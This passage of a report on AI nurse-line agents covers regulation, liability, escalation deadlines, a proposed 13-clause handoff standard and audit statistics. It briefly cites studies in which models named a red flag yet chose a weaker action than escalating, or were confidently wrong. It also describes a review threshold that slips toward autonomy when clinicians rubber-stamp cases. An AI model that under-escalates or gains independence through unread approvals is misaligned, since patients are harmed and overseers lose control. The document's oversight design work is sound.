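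For handoffs, the most useful part of the FDA's guidance covers what a recommendation should contain. The agency wants the software to point out missing or corrupted data and to put the facts that matter most for the decision first, so that the clinician isn't overloaded. A handoff message should do the same, because clinicians may mistake a deferral without details for an all-clear.

### Guidance and certification for American hospitals

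In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which includes health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety reporting, bias assessment and training. Under the guidance, hospitals should check a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about patients, and should report harm and near misses involving AI confidentially to an independent body. An escalation that nobody read would be a good candidate for such a report. However, the guidance contains no duty to ensure that a human can intervene or has time to do so.

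In 2026 the Joint Commission turned this into a voluntary certification. It covers five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman reports that CHAI published detailed playbooks alongside it. In August, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the certification, according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The Joint Commission certifies the organisation, not its individual AI tools, so certification doesn't establish that staff answer a particular agent's escalations in time.

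A nurse staffing rule that doesn't concern AI addresses the problem more directly. *'Defining moment' for nursing*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that since 2026 hospitals have had to meet a staffing goal to get Joint Commission accreditation. They need a registered nurse on duty at all hours and "an adequate number" of licensed nurses. An inspector could reasonably ask whether a hospital had counted its agents' escalations when it decided how many nurses were adequate.

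### Priority levels in the alarm standard

IEC 60601-1-8 applies to alarms on medical electrical equipment, such as bedside monitors. It would not normally cover an agent that only answers the phone, but equipment manufacturers have had to think for years about how to tell staff that something is urgent.

The standard has three priorities, high, medium and low, which depend on how severe the harm could be and how soon it could happen. *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care*, a paper on hospital alerting software, gives the three categories for timing: harm is "immediate" if it can develop before anyone would usually have time to correct the problem by hand, "prompt" if there is usually enough time, and "delayed" if it would take longer still. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, which reproduces the standard's notes, puts "immediate" at seconds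 to several minutes and gives a stopped heart as one example. These figures describe how quickly the patient may come to harm and are not deadlines for staff.

*When is an Alarm not an Alarm* (O'Brien, 2018) describes a draft amendment under which caregivers must interrupt their work for a high-priority alarm and replan it for a medium-priority one. On a nurse line, high priority would mean leaving the current caller, and medium priority would mean phoning the patient next. A slow brain bleed would probably not count as "immediate", but the patient who called at 18:50 should still come before every routine call-back.

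An alarm's priority "only suggests" how fast to respond, and the operator makes the final assessment. This is sensible, since the nurses filmed in Philadelphia were good at picking out real emergencies. But a manufacturer can therefore comply fully even if nobody answers the alarms on the monitors it sells.

The IEC (2020) amendment also distinguishes systems that guarantee delivery of an alarm from those that only provide information, which would help buyers of AI agents. An agent that puts escalations in a shared inbox is the second kind, and a hospital should not treat it as an alarm system. Even guaranteed delivery only gets the message to the nurse's device.

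Har-El's *A.1 General guidance* states that an alarm system should make the operator more likely to detect the problem and respond correctly than if there were no alarm. It also warns that too many false alarms can make the system less effective, but doesn't specify how many is too many.

### Who answers for an unread handoff

Suppose the agent escalates the dizzy patient's call at 18:52, nobody opens the message, and the patient dies. An American court would ask whether the clinicians and the hospital had taken reasonable care. Palmieri and colleagues explain that courts base this standard partly on guidance from reputable organisations. Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI assigns governance and monitoring to hospitals, so a physician who is sued could cite it to shift responsibility to the hospital.

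Small hospitals would struggle to defend themselves. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many buy AI off the shelf and trust the vendor's assurances. Among hospitals that use AI, 61% had tested its accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Palmieri and colleagues note that courts may make some allowance for limited resources.

The law differs between countries and contracts matter too, but a fair division would depend on where the handoff failed.

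| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| A nurse accepted the case and then did nothing | The nurse, and usually the hospital as employer |
| The message went to someone who had gone home, or to a nurse with far too many cases | The hospital |
| The agent missed a red flag, or reported an escalation that it never sent | The developer, and the hospital if it had not tested the agent properly |

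Developers don't always accept their share of liability. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its prescribing system, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Participants at a November 2025 PHTI workshop considered liability unresolved, including for failing to escalate an acute risk. They noted that the clinician in charge has been liable for most medical technology, and that developers may have to accept liability for what autonomous systems do.

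Good records would settle many of these cases. When an infant died in the Kenyan study, nobody could tell whether the clinician had seen the red alerts. The EU requires an AI system's logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for this purpose because patients often have years to sue.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to land on the person closest to the accident, whatever the records show. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in her analogy the human operator is the part that crumples, taking the blame for a system they had little control over. A triage nurse fits this description well, because the nurse's name is on the case even though the nurse did not choose the agent, its threshold or the number of staff on duty.

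Researchers at the University of York argue that we normally hold people responsible for what they control and understand, and that AI that recommends treatment for sepsis weakens both conditions. The system may have less information than the clinician at the bedside, and it often can't explain its decision.

The counterargument is that patients are safer when a particular person is accountable for them. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wants "clear lines of responsibility" in place before Utah reduces physicians' review of AI renewals. The College does not explain how this protects patients, but one way is by preventing confusion after a shift change about who is watching for a scan result, which gives the responsible doctor a reason to check.

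This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but only if that person can do the job. Making a nurse responsible for 40 unread escalations doesn't give the nurse time to read them. If responsibility begins when the nurse clicks "accept", a nurse who is already behind has a reason not to click. The hospital should therefore remain responsible for every case that nobody has accepted, which also gives it a reason to find out why cases are waiting.

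### The dispute over reviewing every case

None of the four texts requires a clinician to review everything an agent does. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but this rule covers only remote biometric identification and has exceptions. For medical AI, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks".

On 25 June 2026, the College wrote to Utah's medical licensing board about the state's plan to let Doctronic's agent eventually renew prescriptions before, or without, a physician's review. The College objects to renewals without "contemporaneous physician review and accountability". It argues that renewals are often harder than they look, because the right decision may depend on new symptoms, laboratory results or a change in the goals of treatment. A refill request can also be when somebody notices that a patient is getting worse. Stanford Law School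 adds that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other preventive care.

The American College of Physicians urges the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. It is right that agreement between the agent and Doctronic's physicians can't establish this, and it wants evaluations to count the clinically significant problems that the agent misses. Its case for physician review is less complete. The College warns that clinicians place undue trust in AI recommendations, which is also a reason to doubt how much their review would catch, and it proposes no limit on how many renewals one physician may review.

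Many participants in PHTI's workshop thought the greater danger was patients going without care. About 120 million American adults, nearly half, have high blood pressure, and only one in four of them has it under control. The participants wanted to compare AI with the care people get now, which for some is none. The workshop's report calls human review "not scalable for each autonomous action" and suggests that other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. The participants included developers and investors, who would profit from less review, but also clinical experts and federal officials.

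The claim about scale is convincing for PHTI's example of every message from a mental health chatbot, but less so for prescriptions. If each of the 90 million people with uncontrolled blood pressure had four dose changes a year, and a clinician spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take 12 million hours a year, or about 6,000 full-time jobs. That would be expensive but possible in a country with roughly a million physicians.

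Whether the reviews would be worth the money depends on how many unsafe renewals they catch. Suppose two in every 100 renewals are unsafe and physicians notice a third of those, as in Biro's simulation. Physicians would have to review 150 renewals to stop one that is unsafe, which would take five hours at two minutes each. A physician could see 15 patients for 20 minutes each in that time.

Spending five hours on reviews to prevent one unsafe renewal is reasonable for a blood thinner, but probably too much for a nasal spray. It would also be a mistake to drop the reviews before anyone has measured how many unsafe renewals the agent lets through, because the time needed to stop one depends on that number. If it were one in 1,000, stopping one unsafe renewal would take 100 hours.

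## A standard for deferral, clause by clause

None of these texts sets a workload limit or a response time, so a hospital that buys an agent has to write those rules itself. The 13 clauses below are a proposed standard for a nurse line. They draw on evidence about handoffs, alarms and AI agents, but no hospital has tested them together. Each clause ends with the kind of evidence behind it.

1. The agent asks about every red flag on a list that the hospital's clinicians have approved, and records "yes", "no" or "unknown". A "yes" or an "unknown" goes to a human, however confident the agent is and however long the queue. Evidence: simulation.
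2. If a fact that could change the decision is missing, or two sources disagree, the agent asks once. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the agent hands over the case. Evidence: simulation.
3. The software around the agent blocks any action outside the agent's permissions and passes the request to someone who may decide it. Evidence: argument alone.
4. A patient who asks for a human gets one, at the urgency that the red flags indicate. Evidence: argument alone.
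5. Every handoff has one of three urgency levels, each with a deadline for accepting the case and another for speaking to the patient. Evidence: observation for having levels, argument alone for the exact times.
6. Each clinician receives at most six handoffs an hour from all agents together. Beyond that, the hospital brings in a second clinician, and red-flag cases still go through. Evidence: mathematical models and observation.
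7. The handoff message has at most 80 words. It gives the urgency, the reason, the facts with their sources, what nobody has assessed, what the agent has done, the request, and what will happen if nobody answers. Evidence: observation and experiments.
8. The message goes to one named person who is on duty. Evidence: observation.
9. That person accepts the case by stating a plan. Evidence: observation.
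10. If the deadline passes, the software phones the next named person and the agent starts the holding action. This continues until somebody acts. Evidence: observation within a trial.
11. At a shift change, the outgoing clinician keeps each case until a named successor accepts it. Evidence: observation.
12. For each task, the hospital chooses in advance a holding action that protects the patient until a human is free. Evidence: argument alone.
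13. A log records every answer, message, name and time. Staff can add corrections but can't delete entries. Evidence: observation, from very few cases.

| Urgency | Example | A named person accepts within | A clinician speaks to the patient within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Signs of a stroke | 1 minute | 1 minute, after the agent has told the patient to call an ambulance |
| Urgent | A blow to the head in a patient on a blood thinner | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
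| Routine | A renewal with an overdue blood test | 4 hours | 1 working day |

### What sets off a handoff

None of the triggers uses the agent's stated confidence, which has been a poor guide to its mistakes. In simulated tests, Zheng and colleagues found that models often identified the red flag in their written reasons but then chose a weaker action than escalation. A rule that acts on the recorded answer doesn't depend on the model choosing to escalate.

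A list of red flags will always miss some emergencies, such as a heart attack that the patient describes only as tiredness. The agent should therefore be allowed to escalate a case that no rule covers, but never to cancel a red flag. Rules also raise false alarms. Zheng's word detectors flagged suicidal thoughts that a patient had denied or had only had in the past. Asking directly about suicidal thoughts today would avoid most of these false alarms.

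According to *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), running the model five times can correct a diagnosis that varies between similar conditions, but it can't make up for missing objective evidence. When that evidence is missing, the agent has to ask the patient or find a human who can get the answer. Patients often don't know the answer, and a handoff for every gap would swamp the nurses, so the clause covers only facts that could change the decision.

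Because of limits on its authority, the agent will pass staff some cases it would have handled well. This is unavoidable where the law requires a clinician to decide, but a hospital can relax its own limits once it has measured how well the agent performs.

The right to a human could add a lot to the nurses' workload. If a fifth of the 884 callers whom the agent keeps each week asked for a nurse, the nurses would have 177 more calls and almost 18 more hours of work a week. Most of these callers can wait in the routine queue, as long as the agent tells them how long the wait is.

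### Deadlines and the hourly limit

Nobody has compared a three-minute deadline with a ten-minute one, so the times in the table are judgements. *Push notifications for critical labs results* describes a hospital where laboratory staff alerted clinicians to dangerous results. In a typical week, most of these cases took up to about ten minutes, and technicians said the slower ones often involved the wrong clinician or no call back. Three minutes is therefore demanding, although the nurses filmed in Philadelphia reached actionable alarms in under a minute. Deadlines that staff can't meet do harm because each missed one sets off another interruption.

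The hourly limit has a precedent in laboratories that screen cervical smears for cancer, where people look for a few abnormal slides among many normal ones. The American rule, reproduced by OMB.report, bars anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Each screener also has a personal limit, based partly on a check of 10% of the cases they called negative, which the laboratory must reassess at least every six months. In August 2026, New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed a maximum of 80 gynaecological slides in a working day of at least eight hours, an average of no more than ten an hour.

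Six handoffs an hour is half of what a nurse can clear at five minutes each. In the simple queue model, about one case in nine would wait more than 15 minutes for the nurse to start, but few of those would be urgent if the nurse took urgent cases first. Without a limit, the number of handoffs can grow far too high. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which covers investigations in the American veterans' health system, describes a clinician who, while covering for a colleague, received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal test result.

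Patients can still fall after the limit is reached, so it can't be a reason to hold back a red flag for the seventh patient. The hospital should use the limit to decide when to call in another clinician and when to pause work that the agent generates itself. A hospital without a second clinician will exceed the limit on busy evenings, but it will at least know how often this happens.

A fixed limit also goes out of date. In a public comment on the smear rule, Roberson (2012) objected that the limit of 100 predated automated screening. If better messages let nurses review a case safely in two minutes, a limit of six an hour would be too low. The hospital should recalculate the limit from measured review times, but only if the nurses are still catching errors at that speed. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that names time as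 one of four conditions for real oversight, along with knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene.

### One named recipient

Alerting two people can be less safe than alerting one. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its clinics. Four weeks later, nobody had acted on 92 of them (7.7%), and the odds of this were about twice as high when the alert had gone to two clinicians than when it had gone to one.

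Each clinician may have assumed the other would act. When the researchers phoned, seven clinicians said somebody else was responsible. But the software sent a second alert only if someone other than the patient's regular doctor had ordered the scan, and those cases may be harder to follow up anyway. The study still gives a good reason to have one owner at a time.

Opening an alert made little difference to whether clinicians acted on it. They failed to act on 7.3% of the alerts that somebody had opened and 9.7% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The proposal therefore calls for a typed plan instead of a click. Typing a plan takes time, and a nurse may start pasting the same sentence into every case, so the hospital also has to measure what happens next.

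Routing depends on details of software and staffing. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* describes a software setting that wrongly left patients' regular doctors off the list of recipients when someone else had ordered the test. In the veterans' investigations, biopsy results went to a clinician who was on maternity leave with nobody covering. An agent should take the recipient's name from the current rota, and a test message at the start of each shift would show whether the rota is right.

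Some clinics have nobody to name. Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* quotes a comment in *The Lancet* that calls oversight "premised on continuous human availability" unrealistic where clinicians care for very large numbers of patients. This is a serious objection, since patients there may have no alternative to the agent. Such a clinic should limit the agent to tasks with a holding action that is safe until morning, rather than name a doctor who is asleep, which would only hide the lack of cover.

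A short message can leave out the most important fact, so it should link to the call recording. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a concise record of the inputs, the evidence and the rules the agent checked, and warns against persuasive free-form explanations. The warning is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it is consistent with the experiments in which convincing reasoning led physicians to trust wrong answers.

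### When nobody answers

Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016), in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, tested escalating reminders as part of a randomised trial. They had found 369 patients with possible signs of cancer that nobody had followed up. They first sent the clinician a secure email. If nothing happened within a week, they phoned the clinician or a nurse up to three times, and if they reached no one, they told the clinic's director.

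| Step | Patients at this step | Patients who then got follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Secure email | 369 | 41 (11%) |
| Phone call | 328 | 225 (69%) |
| Clinic director | 11 | 5 (45%) |

Phone calls worked much better than email, and calling a nurse worked as well as calling the clinician. But these percentages overstate the effect of the ladder, because while 73% of these patients eventually got follow-up, so did 52% of the control group, whose clinicians received no reminders.

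Of the 98 patients who still had no follow-up, the researchers had reached somebody by phone for 92. They escalated to the director only when nobody answered, so escalation stopped if a clinician answered but then did nothing. On a nurse line, escalation should continue until somebody acts. The delays in the study lasted weeks, and a nurse with a patient on hold may respond quite differently, but it is easy to build the same gap into an agent that stops escalating once a handoff is marked "accepted".

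Every extra escalation step interrupts another person, usually a senior one. If the nurse in charge gets several escalated calls each evening, the hospital has too few nurses on the line, and adding steps won't help.

### Shift changes, holding actions and logs

If a successor must accept each case, an outgoing nurse will sometimes have to stay late. A paid overlap of 10 or 15 minutes would cover most of that extra time, and is worth paying for to avoid leaving a case without an owner.

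Some mathematical models would also send fewer cases to clinicians who have worked many hours. The proposal has no such rule because the evidence for fatigue on phone lines is weak. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied specialist nurses on Sweden's national advice line. They compared morning-shift nurses with colleagues who had started later, during the hours when both were working, and compared calls before and after breaks. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their usual urgency rating and to rate calls as more urgent. In every main test, the data favoured no difference by more than 22 to 1.

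*Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* cites contrary evidence that nurses triage more cautiously the longer they work without a break. The Swedish study is more convincing because the researchers specified their tests in advance and the phone line assigns calls almost at random. But the study measured nurses' ratings, not missed emergencies, so tired nurses may still make more mistakes.

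Holding actions move work and cost to someone else. An unnecessary trip to the emergency department takes up a patient's evening and may bring a bill. The hospital should therefore count these trips and treat a rising number as a sign that it needs more nurses.

The case for a log comes mostly from incidents such as the infant's death in Kenya. Nurses may reasonably fear that managers will use the log to discipline them for slow replies, so managers should see figures for the whole line, and individual records should be used only for investigating harm and for training. A log that nobody can delete from also conflicts with patients' right to have their data erased, and published designs have not solved this problem either.

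### Two published designs

Shahid, Suttie and Black published the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* in June 2026. It is an open format for recording work that people and AI agents share in any industry. Several of its parts closely match the proposal.

An agent that declines a task under CHAP must declare this and give a category, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit of authority. A hospital can then distinguish a decision not to act from a crash or timeout. An agent can also ask a human a short question with fixed answers, a deadline and a default if nobody replies, which is how a holding action should work. At the end of a shift, the outgoing person proposes a handoff with the status, the next action and any obstacles, and the software reassigns the tasks once the receiver accepts. Every step goes into a log that participants can only add to.

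CHAP leaves some dangerous choices to the buyer. In its example of a night shift, the handoff goes to a group, which again leaves open who is watching each case. The format also allows handoffs to individuals, and a hospital should require them. Another example lets less critical work skip routine review when the agent's confidence is at least 0.85. The models that Zheng's team tested were often that confident when they were wrong, so many of their mistakes would have escaped review under this rule.

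Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP can't stop a person from approving something without reading it, and they list empirical evaluation as future work. Two versions of the software pass the same technical tests, which is evidence that the format works as written but not that it makes anyone safer.

*AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) deals mainly with the decision to escalate. The system assesses itself in four layers: it estimates how uncertain its prediction is; checks whether the prediction fits the context and can be explained; looks for ethical problems and misleading proxies for the real goal; and adjusts its own governance while a human stays in command. Any of these checks can send the case to a human.

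Roy presents a mathematical concept and describes empirical testing as the next phase. Checking context as well as uncertainty is sound, since in simulation, rules about missing and conflicting information did much better than confidence. But a system that decides when it needs oversight can fail when its assessment of itself is wrong. A hospital could use Roy's layers to add escalations beyond a minimum guaranteed by fixed red flags, and use a format like CHAP to hand the case to a person.

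### The 18:50 call from start to finish

At 18:50, the patient on a blood thinner calls about dizziness after a fall. The agent asks whether she is alone and whether she hit her head. It then asks when she fell, when the dizziness began, and whether she has vomited, become drowsy or confused, or noticed weakness or trouble speaking. She is 74, her husband is with her, and she hit her head on a kitchen counter at 16:30. She has been dizzy since 18:00 and has a mild headache. She answers no to the other questions. If she had answered yes to any of them, the agent would have told her to call an ambulance immediately.

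The agent escalates at 18:52 because a blow to the head in a patient on a blood thinner is a red flag. It does not use its own estimate of the risk to decide. If the patient had been unsure whether she hit her head, the agent would also have escalated on the "unknown".

The message goes to the day nurse whose name is on the rota for that line until 19:00:

> This is urgent. Please accept by 18:55 and speak to the patient by 19:07. She may have bleeding inside the skull, which has not been assessed. Please rule this out first. She is 74 and takes apixaban, according to her medication list. She says she fell at 16:30 and hit her head, has been dizzy since 18:00, and has a mild headache. No vomiting, weakness or drowsiness has been reported. Her husband is with her. She is on the line now and has not been given any advice yet. If she becomes drowsy or weak, or vomits, she needs an ambulance.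 If nobody accepts by 18:55, the agent will send her to the emergency department. Please reply with your plan.

That is 76 words, and it follows the order of I-PASS.

Meanwhile, the agent tells the patient that a nurse needs to speak to her because she hit her head and takes a blood thinner. It asks her to stay on the line and says that no human has looked at her case yet. It also tells her to go to the emergency department if no nurse is free by 18:55.

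At 18:55 the day nurse is still on another call. The software takes the case off the day nurse's list and phones the nurse in charge of the shift. Without waiting for an answer, the agent tells the patient to go to the emergency department now, with her husband driving and her tablets in her bag, and to call an ambulance if she becomes drowsy, vomits or feels weak. It keeps the call open while they get ready.

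The nurse in charge accepts at 18:57 with the reply, "I'll speak to her now and warn the emergency department." At 18:59 the nurse talks to the patient, whose speech is clear, and agrees that she can travel by car.

The shift ends at 19:00, but someone still has to check that the patient arrived. The nurse in charge keeps the case until 19:03, when a named night nurse accepts it and writes, "I'll check at 19:30 that she's there. If she isn't and doesn't answer, I'll send an ambulance." At 19:30 the department confirms that she has arrived, and the night nurse closes the case.

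If the nurse in charge hadn't answered either, the software would have phoned the on-call doctor at 18:58. At 19:00 it would have replaced the outgoing staff's names with those of the night shift and kept counting from 18:52. Restarting the clock at the shift change would have hidden an eight-minute delay.

A hospital could reasonably skip the first three minutes and send her to the emergency department at 18:52. On the earlier figures, she should go unless a nurse can bring her estimated risk below 1%, which is hard to do by phone. The short wait is worth it mainly because a nurse might hear slurred speech and choose an ambulance over a car.

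### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Calls the agent kept that needed a human, as a share of the kept calls that a nurse audits | 2 of 884 (0.2%) if a nurse audited every kept call |
| Unnecessary escalations | Calls the agent could safely have finished, as a share of all calls it handed over | 98 of 116 (84%) |
| Time to acknowledgement | From sending the message to a named person's acceptance | 5 minutes for the 18:50 call |
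| Time to action | From sending the message to a clinician's first step for the patient | 7 minutes for the 18:50 call |
| Seeded errors caught | Planted errors that staff correct, as a share of all planted errors | About a third in Biro's simulation |

For both times, the hospital should report the slowest tenth of cases and the share past the deadline. An average can look fine while a few patients wait an hour, as happened with alarms on the children's ward.

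The shares of missed and unnecessary escalations can only be interpreted together, because an agent can improve either one by making the other worse. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) recommends that, before evaluating an agent, developers declare how much worse a missed escalation is than an unnecessary one, and that a clinical governance group review the figure. Otherwise a vendor could pick whichever weighting made its product look good.

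Seeded errors matter most when an agent learns from its reviewers. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) describes a system that refers a case to a clinician when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises by 0.001 each time the clinician accepts the system's decision and falls by 0.001 each time the clinician changes that decision. The system therefore becomes more independent whenever clinicians change fewer than half of its decisions. A clinician who approves 100 cases without reading them raises the threshold by 0.1, just as if all 100 had been correct. Under a safer rule, the threshold would rise only after an audit of cases the system did not refer, and only while staff were catching most seeded errors.

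### How many kept calls to audit

Suppose the agent wrongly keeps one in every 200 of the calls it handles alone. The chance that a single randomly chosen call is fine is 199/200, or 0.995, so the chance of finding no mistakes in n calls is 0.995ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the hospital needs 0.995ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 598

An audit of 5% of the agent's 884 kept calls covers about 44 a week. The table assumes six minutes for each.

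| Calls audited | Weeks needed | Nursing time | Chance of finding at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1 | 4.4 hours | 20% |
| 139 | 3 | 14 hours | 50% |
| 322 | 7 | 32 hours | 80% |
| 598 | 14 | 60 hours | 95% |

A week without a mistake therefore means very little. If the hospital audited 10% of kept calls, the share the American smear rule requires for negative cases, it would reach 598 audited calls in about seven weeks.

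If the nurse finds no mistakes in 598 calls, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true mistake rate is below one in 200. If the nurse finds one mistake, it would take about 950 calls with no others to reach the same confidence. A nurse who recognises only 80% of mistakes would need to review 748 calls without finding any, and one who reads only the agent's summary would need to review far more. The nurse should listen to the recording and check what happened to the patient afterwards.

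A hospital can run a similar test before it lets the agent handle any calls alone. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* describes a test in which the agent may keep cases only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its accuracy on local cases reaches the hospital's target. If neither a single run nor five runs of the model can meet the target, every case goes to a clinician. With a target of 99.5% and 95% confidence, this method would require at least 539 kept cases with no failures.

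A limit of one missed emergency in 200 kept calls is lax for this nurse line. With 884 kept calls a week, it would allow more than four missed emergencies, when only about 20 callers a week have an emergency. The agent in the example misses two a week, or one in 442 kept calls. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of those misses, nurses would have to audit about 1,320 calls, which would take 132 hours. A hospital that wants to detect such rare mistakes quickly should also match kept calls against later emergency visits, as suggested for Duke.
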